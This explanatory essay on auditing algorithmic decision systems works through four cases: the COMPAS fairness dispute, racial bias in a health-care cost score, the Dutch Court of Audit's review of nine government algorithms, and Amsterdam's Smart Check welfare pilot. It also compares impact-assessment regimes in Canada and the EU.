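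Judges and defendants are both relying parties, but they need different numbers. Calibration shows a judge how likely someone with a given score is to reoffend. It doesn't show how likely the software is to flag a defendant who won't reoffend, which matters more to such a defendant.

The effect of unequal error rates also depends on how the court uses the score. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which flagged defendants get a longer penalty and everyone else a shorter one. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups is then the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag meant 30 more days in jail, then at ProPublica's rates, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve an average of about six more days than white defendants who did not. If a flag meant a place on a treatment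 programme, the same difference in error rates might work in Black defendants' favour.

A system can meet one of these standards, calibration or equal error rates, and still be bad. A court could give every Black defendant in Broward County a score of 51 per cent and every white defendant a score of 39 per cent. Going by ProPublica's data, those scores would be perfectly calibrated, but they would be pure racial profiling. Similarly, Northpointe could have closed the gap in false positives without helping anybody, by randomly flagging more harmless white defendants as high risk.

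Chouldechova leans towards giving up predictive parity for at least some uses, if necessary by setting a different threshold for each race. Race-specific thresholds would probably face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Chouldechova also maintains that fairness is a social and ethical concept that no statistic can settle.

ProPublica's subtitle called the software "biased against blacks", which was more than its table could support. Any score that passed Northpointe's test was bound to show some imbalance, so the imbalance alone cannot show that Northpointe did anything wrong. But the theorem doesn't change what happened to the 805 people in the first row, and it doesn't make the size of the gap inevitable. Chouldechova found the gap even among defendants with few previous offences who were charged with minor ones. The odds of a false alarm were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants,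 and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, record and charge.

Both sides also relied on arrests, which are only a rough measure of crime. FBI figures that Chouldechova cites show police clearing 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes. Some of the people in the first row probably reoffended without getting caught. If police catch Black offenders more readily than white ones, the groups differ less in their conduct than in their arrests, and a score can be well calibrated for arrest while overstating the risk that Black defendants pose. Neither ProPublica's measure nor Northpointe's would reveal this. Detecting it would require another source of information about who had committed crimes, and nobody had one.

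Courts kept using the software. In July 2016, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. The court also required a written warning that some studies had raised questions about the software's treatment of minorities.

### The health-care score

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial health care score that American hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for extra help. The help includes dedicated nurses and additional appointments, so places are scarce. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year in the United States.

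At the hospital in the study, the software automatically put forward anyone in the top 3 per cent of scores. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who decided whether the programme would suit them. The researchers had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. They also knew the software's inputs and what its maker had trained it to predict. The maker had no part in the study, and the researchers contacted it only after they had finished.

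Obermeyer and colleagues knew about the conflict between fairness measures and chose a form of calibration. The hospital used the score to find patients with complex health needs, so patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. Instead, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients at a given score also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

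Without the internal records, the audit would have had to stop there, much as Buolamwini and Gebru could only suggest why face software failed on darker-skinned women. The software did not use race, so the cause was not obvious. But the researchers knew that it used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's costs the next year. When they compared scores with costs instead of illness, nearly all the bias vanished. At the middle of the range of scores, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

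The score predicted costs accurately for both races, but using cost to measure illness introduced a bias. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but insurance does not provide transport, time off work or a doctor they trust. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was also Black. A program trained on medical bills will rate patients as fairly healthy if they need treatment but don't get it.

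The researchers ran a simulation to measure how this affected selection. They swapped a white patient above the automatic cut-off with a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

That famous figure is a measure of the gap, not a forecast. The simulation used illnesses that the hospital had already recorded, which no prediction can do, and it let in sicker Black patients but not the sicker white patients who had also missed out. A second experiment better indicates what a new version could achieve. The researchers trained new programs on the hospital's data, changing only the prediction target. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top group when the target was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was the cost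 of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

Predicting illness instead of cost made the score somewhat less accurate about spending. The top group's share of all costs fell from 16.5 to 12.1 per cent, while its share of active chronic conditions rose from 10.5 to 14.8 per cent. That seems a good trade-off for a programme meant to help ill people.

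Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and choosing the sickest among them would have made it 26.9 per cent.

### What happened to the product

The maker was more receptive to the result than Northpointe had been to ProPublica's. It repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million insured patients and got the same result. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to test a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The paper describes plans to put an improved version into the product, with the researchers working unpaid. The 84 per cent reduction comes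 from the trial on the maker's data, so it does not show how hospitals' choices changed.

The maker must have responded this way partly because it could hardly argue that a tool for finding patients with complex needs should rank a sicker patient level with a healthier one. People agreed on the purpose of that tool, but not on the purpose of COMPAS, where reducing one kind of error means accepting more of another, and a mistake may harm strangers.

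The paper did not name the product, but New York regulators identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. On 25 October 2019, the state's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. They told the company to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes the departments as calling the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". No outcome of the inquiry seems to have become public.

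### Predicting the wrong thing well

An auditor who had accepted cost as the target would have passed this software. Something close to this happened in 2016, when the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared the ten most widely used tools of this kind, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues do not regard the choice of cost as foolish, because insurers record costs carefully, the care programmes exist partly to save money, and non-profit hospitals and academics had built similar tools. The bias was hard to see because everybody in the field had made the same reasonable choice.

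Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, draw a wider conclusion from the case. They argue that an audit which begins after an organisation has fixed the objective may simply certify an unfair policy. "Bias laundering" is their name for this, though they do not suggest that auditors do it on purpose. Auditors should therefore ask who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered. They should also ask who controls the system, who gains from it and who bears its errors, and whether the people affected can challenge a decision. (The article credits the rise to 46.5 per cent to replacing cost with a better measure of need, which is looser than what the simulation did.)

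Asking who chose an algorithm's objective is useful and takes little effort. In this case, it would have drawn attention to the choice of cost, which someone might then have questioned. But the question probably would not have been enough. More or less the whole industry had chosen cost, for reasons that sounded sensible, and an auditor could have written that down and moved on. The harm showed up in the medical records. Asking who chose the target helps an auditor know where to look, but somebody still has to measure the target against what it stands for.

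The question also goes beyond what a financial auditor has to decide. An auditor who reports that a hospital should rank patients by illness, or that a court should not score defendants at all, is making a policy judgement. Two competent auditors could disagree about it without either making an error.

### Choosing a criterion and defending it

Accountants have similar disputes, but they settle most of them before the audit starts. A company that bought a building for $2 million in 1990 might be able to sell it for $10 million today. Both figures are true, but a balance sheet can use only one as the building's value, and accounting standards determine which. A critic who thinks the rule is bad can dispute it with the body that wrote it, but that disagreement doesn't invalidate the auditor's opinion.

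ProPublica and Obermeyer and colleagues had no such body behind them, so each had to choose a measure and persuade readers that it was the right one. Many readers accepted nearly all of ProPublica's numbers but rejected its conclusion. The health-care audit held up better, largely because its criterion came from the software's stated purpose. That approach works only where the purpose is clear and widely accepted.

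There was no agreed standard of materiality either. Northpointe treated 63 and 59 per cent as equal, and Obermeyer and colleagues treated $5,147 and $4,995 as roughly the same. Both judgements are sensible, but each group made its own. An auditor who can choose both the measure and the size of gap that counts, even after seeing the results, could find bias in almost any score or clear it. Publishing all the figures, as ProPublica did, gives some protection because others can then apply a different test.

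The theorem allows for a standard for risk scores, but the standard would have to favour one measure over another, as the rule about the building does, and somebody would need the authority to choose. Legislators sometimes make that choice. New York City's law on hiring software uses the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects each group, regardless of whether its predictions come true. An auditor could apply that measure to COMPAS without knowing which defendants had reoffended.

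## The Dutch state auditor's review of nine government algorithms

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined whether the organisations using nine government algorithms could show that they had the risks under control, whereas the COMPAS dispute was about how a score treated the people it rated. The Court relied mainly on documentation review, which means checking the records of how an organisation designed, trained, tested and governed a system.

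Irrgang (2021) explains in *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit* that the Court, the country's state auditor, audits the ministries' annual reports every year, covering each minister's spending, management and results. The Court is independent of the government and has no contract with the bodies it examines, so its review of the algorithms was a third-party audit. Unlike the researchers who tested Facebook, it can demand files, but it cannot order anyone to change anything.

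The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court drew one up in consultation with many public bodies and published it in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The Court tested the list before relying on it, according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in a journal for state auditors.

### The nine systems

*Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full Dutch report by the Court (Algemene Rekenkamer in Dutch), explains how the auditors chose the nine algorithms. They wanted systems that mattered to citizens or businesses, and they favoured those they thought most likely to go wrong. Each system also had to be in use, which excluded a risk model linked to the childcare benefits scandal because officials had switched the model off in 2020.

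| Organisation | What the system does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence agency | Assesses medical fitness to drive | Met the requirements |
| Fine collection agency | Matches number plates to addresses | Met the requirements |
| Inlichtingenbureau, a data exchange for councils | Compares files to check welfare payments | Met the requirements |
| Enterprise agency | Scores applications for COVID-19 business support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
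| Benefits department | Assesses claims for housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Identity data office | Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed on several counts |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several counts |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Failed on several counts |

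All three systems that passed were technically simple. The only two complex ones, the photo check and the police forecast, both failed. Because the sample was picked for risk, it can't show how common such failures are. When members of the lower house of parliament asked for a percentage, the Court replied that it could not estimate one, partly because there was no central list of the government's algorithms (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2023).

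### How the auditors reached a verdict

Eight of the Court's questions concern governance, such as whether the organisation has set a goal for the system and put its agreements with suppliers in writing. Another 24 cover the model and its data, including bias and the checks that match input to output so that nobody's case is lost. Fifteen concern privacy, including whether the organisation has done the data protection impact assessment that European law requires for risky uses of personal data. The IT questions cover points such as who can change the software and whether people lose access when they leave. The Court has no separate list for ethics, but linked questions under the other headings to four principles: human autonomy, preventing harm, fairness, and transparency.

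Each organisation had to explain how it limited every risk and supply documents to prove it. The auditors also interviewed staff. At least two auditors then graded each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. The organisation could comment and send more documents, after which the auditors graded the safeguards again.

Next, the auditors rated the risk that remained. If a safeguard was ineffective, they rated the risk high unless the context or another measure reduced it. A system failed if the remaining risk was high on any of the 12 key elements in the report's summary chart.

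This resembles the way a financial auditor combines inherent risk with control risk. A system could fail for poor password control as well as for never having been tested for bias, so the finding that six of nine failed does not mean that six treated people unfairly. At the enterprise agency, the benefits department and the Social Insurance Bank, the main fault was that managers could not show that only the right staff had access to the data or the software. That is a real weakness in systems that pay out billions of euros, though the government told MPs it knew of no incident caused by poor IT management of an algorithm.

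### Passport photos

The identity data office had hired a supplier to build and run its photo check under a contract without clear terms about the algorithm. The office did not know which features of a photo the software used, could not verify that the software still worked as intended, and had not done a privacy assessment. The Court warned that the software might reject photos of some nationalities more often, but had no evidence either way.

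The government replied in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022) that the software checks only the size and position of the head, that these features have nothing to do with who the person is, and that an official makes the decision. But the software finds the head partly from the contrast between pixels, which could vary with skin colour, so the reply is only partly reassuring.

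Britain had a comparable system that outsiders could test. In 2020 the BBC ran photos of more than 1,000 politicians through the Home Office's online passport checker. It marked 22 per cent of the darker-skinned women's pictures as poor quality, compared with 14 per cent for lighter-skinned women. Documents the Home Office released in 2019 showed that it knew people with very dark or very light skin had trouble getting a photo accepted, and had launched the service anyway. The BBC's test could not have shown that officials knew about the problem.

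The Dutch office had data for a similar test. When an official accepts a photo against the software's advice, linked systems store the photo and the official's reason, and keep both for 16 years. Comparing those photos by skin colour would have given some idea of whether the software wrongly objected to some groups more than others.

### The police forecasts

The police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS) estimated the chance of burglary, street robbery and other offences in each area and did not score individuals. The Court found no check for bias and no privacy assessment. The police had also collected data on nationality that the system did not use.

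The Court worried most about the crime records used to make the forecasts. If officers had patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily, they would have recorded more crime there, and the software would have directed them back there. The government answered that most of the data came from crimes citizens had reported. That limits the effect but doesn't remove it, and people in some neighbourhoods may be more willing to call the police than people in others.

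The Court found that the police used no variables that encourage discrimination, such as nationality or a proxy for it. But a minister later told MPs that CAS had used neighbourhood statistics on income and social status until the end of 2022. These statistics can correlate with ethnicity where ethnic groups live in different areas, so checking the list of variables could not show whether the forecasts were biased.

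The justice minister also disputed the low marks. By the minister's count, the Court had judged 23 of the police's safeguards fully effective. The minister said that in most of the other cases, the police had taken the measure but had not recorded it well enough. If that is right, the system was better than its records suggested. The Court still had good reason to withhold credit, since accepting unrecorded checks would have meant relying largely on the police's word.

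There was also a dispute about the audit criterion. According to an answer to MPs published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the Court had judged the police mostly by Europe's general privacy law, although a separate Dutch law governs police data. The minister's objection was reasonable, but it affects the privacy marks, not the missing bias checks. According to another answer in the Tweede Kamer records, the Court could not say whether the selection criteria were discriminatory because it had not looked more deeply into the algorithm itself.

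### Passing without proof of accuracy

The migration directorate's search compares a person's details with earlier registrations and returns a percentage match. The justice ministry could not see how such a simple tool could be biased. The search may work less well for names with several common spellings in the Latin alphabet, but someone would have to test that.

A more awkward problem for the Court's method is that the data exchange for councils passed the review, although nobody could say whether its alerts were right. The organisation had its responsibilities, privacy and IT controls in order. Among other things, the exchange alerts a council when a welfare claimant also receives welfare from another council, or when official records show a car or a bank account in the claimant's name. When MPs asked how often councils acted on these alerts and how often the alerts were correct, the government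 had no figures.

This gap was fairly common. The auditors found that organisations often took the absence of error messages as proof that a system was working, and that most did not check for bias. An outside test may reveal a bias, but it can't show whether the operator missed it, ignored it or never tested for it.

### Were the faults repaired?

Before publication, the state secretary for digitisation asked the responsible information and privacy officers whether it was safe to keep using the six systems in the meantime, and they said it was. Several organisations rejected some of the findings, and the Court called the responses of the police and the migration directorate worrying. The ministry later promised an impact analysis of the migration search.

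The clearest outcome is that the police stopped using CAS. The newspaper NRC reported this in February 2026, and a minister confirmed it in March in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026). The minister wrote that the system had helped some teams but that its practical value was unclear. An internal review had found that it no longer met current standards, and the police decided that the benefits did not justify the work needed to fix it. This weakens the earlier defence that most of the trouble was poor record-keeping, although standards had also risen since 2022. It is unclear whether the other five systems now meet the Court's requirements.

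In the Court's later, wider survey, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, including 167 experiments. They had not weighed the risks against the benefits for more than half of the systems. For 35 per cent of the systems in use, they did not know whether performance met expectations. Only 5 per cent of the systems appeared in the public register of algorithms. The organisations rated most of their systems as minimal risk. The Court did not check these answers as it had checked the algorithms in 2022. The organisations had little reason to overstate how much they did not know, but they had more reason to understate risk, because European law puts extra duties on high-risk systems.

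### The records a review needs

Many of the missing answers could have come from documents that developers write as they build a system. *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, proposed one such document. Timnit Gebru, a former hardware engineer, and her colleagues modeled it on the datasheets that makers of electronic components supply, which give each part's operating limits and test results. A dataset's creators would explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. A datasheet for the training photos would have given Buolamwini and Gebru some of the evidence they lacked when they tried to explain the errors in face software.

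A model card serves the same purpose for the finished model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short document that gives a model's intended uses, its limits and its error rates for different groups. Their example, a program that detects smiles, was much more likely to label older men as smiling when they weren't.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, built both documents into a procedure for first-party audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). They also borrowed from industries where failures can kill people. Aerospace has long used failure analysis, which lists the ways each part could go wrong, and makers of medical devices keep a "design history file" to show how they developed a product.

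| Stage | What the auditors do | Records it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Compare the planned use with the company's principles and ask whom it could harm | Ethics review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who is involved, interview them and list possible failures | Map of the people involved, interview transcripts, failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Gather the developers' documents and note any that are missing | Checklist, datasheets, model cards |
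| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rate each risk by likelihood and severity | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Weigh the findings and decide what needs fixing | Repair plan, design history file, summary report |

Mapping the Dutch photo check would have shown that only the supplier knew how the software worked. Collection would have shown that the office had no record of the software's error rates, and testing would have required photos of people with a range of skin colours. All this would have happened before launch, when the office could still have refused the product. However, internal auditors work for the organisation that wants to launch the product, which is a weakness of this approach.

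### Records without a second set of books

Documentation review is the kind of algorithm audit closest to a financial audit, because in both the auditor starts from the auditee's own records and asks for the evidence behind them. But a financial auditor can also compare those records with each other and with records kept by outsiders. Under double-entry bookkeeping, a company that sells goods on credit records both the income and the customer's debt. When the customer pays, the company removes the debt and records a higher bank balance, while the customer and the bank record the same payment in their own books. To invent a sale, a company has to make several false entries agree and hope that nobody asks the customer or the bank. To invent sales at McKesson & Robbins, Philip Musica had to invent the other companies as well.

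If a developer writes in a model card that error rates are similar for all groups, auditors have no matching ledger entry or bank record to check the claim against, as they would for a payment. The claim may be true, but someone may also have written it only a week before the audit. Dated logs of changes to the software help to reveal late additions, provided the auditee cannot edit the logs.

Auditors often have no documentation to check. In a 2024 study of more than 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that developers filled in the sections on evaluation and limitations much less often than the one on training. Even a complete card may describe a version that the organisation has since replaced. Financial accounts cover a year that has ended, but a supplier can update software the day after an audit, so a test result is of little use without a version number.

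An auditor who has the saved model and its test data can repeat a test and see whether the results match the card, whereas a financial auditor cannot rerun last year's sales. The Dutch auditors saw most of the models and could follow in outline how they worked. But they graded the organisations' checks instead of running their own, so where nobody had tested for bias, they could only say that they could not rule it out.

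## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and the limits of impact assessment

Before the Court of Audit reviewed its nine algorithms, the Dutch tax authority had used an unchecked model to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. One of the model's inputs was whether the claimant was a Dutch national. Amnesty International (2023) calls the model discriminatory and names it as one cause of the childcare benefits scandal. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and in 2021 the government resigned.

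Amsterdam had begun work in 2019 on its own model, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to show that a government could do this fairly. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the text of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The journalists asked for the code and documents in January 2023 and got them immediately. In other investigations, Lighthouse had fought for more than a year for similar material.

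### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The Smart Check model was meant to take over the caseworker's initial screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model might keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection.

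The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56 for investigators. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each fact added to a score.

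Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two weaknesses in the training data. Whether a case had been worth investigating was partly a matter of opinion, so the model could learn the investigators' prejudices. Also, more than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

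### Assessments and objections

An impact assessment is a structured forecast of a system's effects on people, usually made by its operator before use. Amsterdam made several for Smart Check. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on theQA system in its Algorithm Register, lists assessments of data protection, human rights and AI risks, and a quick check of information security. The city also used the Court of Audit's framework. It consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved.

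City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates that advised the city on welfare. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop, arguing that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's personal data through a model was disproportionate. In response, the city dropped age and some other variables but continued the project.

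Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also objected. He warned that correcting the model for migrants as a group could leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also doubted that a city should judge citizens this way at all, a question that bias tests cannot settle.

### The bias tests

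In 2022 the city tried the model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
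| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests the opposite. ProPublica and Northpointe were divided by the same conflict between measures. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly between groups.

That choice was less protective than it sounds. The figures imply that 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the non-Dutch ones were not worth investigating. If the city had equalised the second row at 15 per cent, the model would still have flagged 28 per cent of these Dutch applicants (15 ÷ 53) and 37 per cent of these non-Dutch applicants (15 ÷ 40).

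By the city's measure, the model also wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, and men 14 per cent more often than women. Unusually, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers, who showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists gave more weight in training to past cases where Western applicants had merited investigation or non-Western applicants had not, and less weight to the opposite combinations. This weakened the link between nationality and the outcome in the data. Afterwards the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and an internal test found the model 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

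The team corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants widened after the reweighting. The city had missed this because it never compared applicants with and without children.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and investigators could now act on the model's flags. The pilot began in April according to the city, but in June according to Lighthouse Reports. City councillors had learned of the project only in March that year, after staff had been working on it for years.

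The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people for investigation than before, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. Lighthouse Reports blames the extra investigations on a threshold set too low for a population with far fewer doubtful cases than the training data. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

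The city's summary on Openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable to the model, reporting that Smart Check seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account of the performance results is more believable because it rests on detailed counts that the city supplied and Lighthouse published. Those counts are also imperfect. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals, and they could not exactly reproduce some of their own earlier results.

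"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the results on bias, though. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, a rate 22 per cent higher. The margin of error on the difference would be about 3 percentage points, so the gap of 2.2 points could be due to chance. If both rates were twice as high, the gap would be just large enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

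Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to test the model for about another year, but conceded that the city could not be certain it did not discriminate. De Zwart advised ending the project in early November 2023. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The city puts the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

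### Where impact assessment came from

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency must describe the environmental effects of a major project, and the alternatives to it, before going ahead. The public can comment on a draft, and opponents can sue if the agency skips a step. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act prohibits only uninformed decisions, so opponents cannot use it to stop a harmful project that the agency has properly described.

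In 2018 Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed something similar in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. Before buying an automated decision system, a public agency would tell the public about it, assess its likely effects and invite comments. Outside researchers would get continuing access to the system, and people could challenge an inadequate assessment.

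Later critics focused on what happens after an assessment is finished. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises the argument of Jacob Metcalf and colleagues that an assessment needs a forum with the power to compel changes. They also warn that the "impacts" an assessor records may not correspond well to the harms people suffer. Amsterdam's bias analysis, for example, examined nationality closely but did not consider parenthood.

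### Canada's questionnaire

Canada made impact assessment compulsory for federal departments in 2019. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete and publish an assessment before it starts using an automated decision system, and must update the assessment when the system changes.

The assessment is an online questionnaire that the department fills in itself. An early version had about 60 questions, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The current one has 65 on risk and 41 on mitigation, meaning the steps the department has taken to reduce the risk. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the maximum scores, shown here beside the marks of an invented system that screens welfare applications:

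| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 27 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The department's score is 90 ÷ 169, or 53 per cent, which puts the system in Level III. The level determines what the department must do next. The main requirements in the directive's April 2024 text were:

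| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must decide | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | A person must decide | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

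A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 mitigation points may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score, which can lower the system's level. The invented system stays at 53 per cent with 61 points, but with 62 its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and it drops to Level II. One more point, perhaps for an extra consultation, would therefore remove the requirement that a person make the final decision on each welfare claim.

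A department that does not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for mitigation questions, where it denies the department credit, but on risk questions it makes the system look safer. If officials in the example could not answer risk questions whose true answers were worth 10 points, the system's score would fall to 80 ÷ 169, or 47 per cent, which would again put it in Level II. The Dutch passport office knew very little about its supplier's photo check, so a rule like this would have lowered the check's risk score.

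The lowest impact level imposes few requirements. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for software that sorts work on employment insurance claims, the department gave the software 30 points for risk and 29 for mitigation. That result, equivalent to 18 per cent on today's scale, put the software in Level I, which requires neither expert review nor notice to claimants. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes how the government has changed both the questions and the scoring, so scores from different years may not be comparable.

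Departments post their assessments on the government's open-data portal, but there seems to be no published count of how many systems that need an assessment have one. The little research on their quality is mostly critical. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined the assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews and found that it contained little about why the tool might cause harm. Officials had to answer yes or no to questions such as whether the stakes were "very high", with no room to explain. The only detail they had to give about the training data was its general type.

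Closed questions let the government score hundreds of different systems on one scale, and they prevent a department from hiding a bad answer in pages of prose. But two officials may reasonably disagree about whether stakes are "very high", and the Treasury Board has since written a guide to make answers more consistent. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), which examines Canada's public register of AI systems, notes that the effect of any impact assessment depends on the incentives of the institution conducting it. In Canada, the department that wants the software also chooses the answers, and a higher score means more work for it.

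### The European duty

Europe's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains a similar duty. Under Article 27, public bodies and private firms that provide public services must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most kinds of high-risk AI system. Businesses that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same. The assessment must cover how and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups it will affect, what harm they might suffer, who will supervise the system, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. A model for selecting welfare applications would almost certainly require this assessment.

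The duty does not apply yet. In the amending regulation, lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready (Council of the EU, 2026). *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published by the European Commission in November 2026, confirms the new date for Article 27. The Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 on the draft questionnaire, which organisations will have to use.

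An organisation must send its results to the national market surveillance authority, but it does not need the authority's approval to start and does not have to publish the full assessment.

### Did the procedure work in Amsterdam?

Amsterdam had done most of what either system requires, and more. It tested its model on past applications, measured its caseworkers by the same standard and published a description of the system. When it could not rule out discrimination, it stopped within months. Compared with the childcare scandal, in which the government accused innocent parents for years, this looks like a success. Amsterdam also compares well with Rotterdam, which told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested its own welfare model for bias against vulnerable groups.

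Critics can reply that the Participation Council objected in March 2022, and the city still tested a faulty model on people who needed money to live. The experts who approved the project and the assessments that supported it did not prevent this. The public register entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes Smart Check as better than a staff member at picking out doubtful applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics, which were predictions that the pilot did not confirm.

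However, the bias in the pilot was probably less harmful than it sounds. Like the caseworkers, the model was biased against women and Dutch nationals, so those applicants might have fared much the same without it. The clearer harm was that more people faced investigation. When the city ended the pilot, it returned to a method it knew was biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff.

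On balance, the procedure was useful as a test of the model but did not predict how it would perform. The project ended because the city had said it would not continue unless it could rule out discrimination, and then collected results that might show it. The paper assessments contributed little to this outcome. The city could have learned much of this with less burden on applicants by running the reweighted model on new applications without acting on its flags, as it had done with the original. That would have delayed the launch but shown whether the correction worked on new cases.

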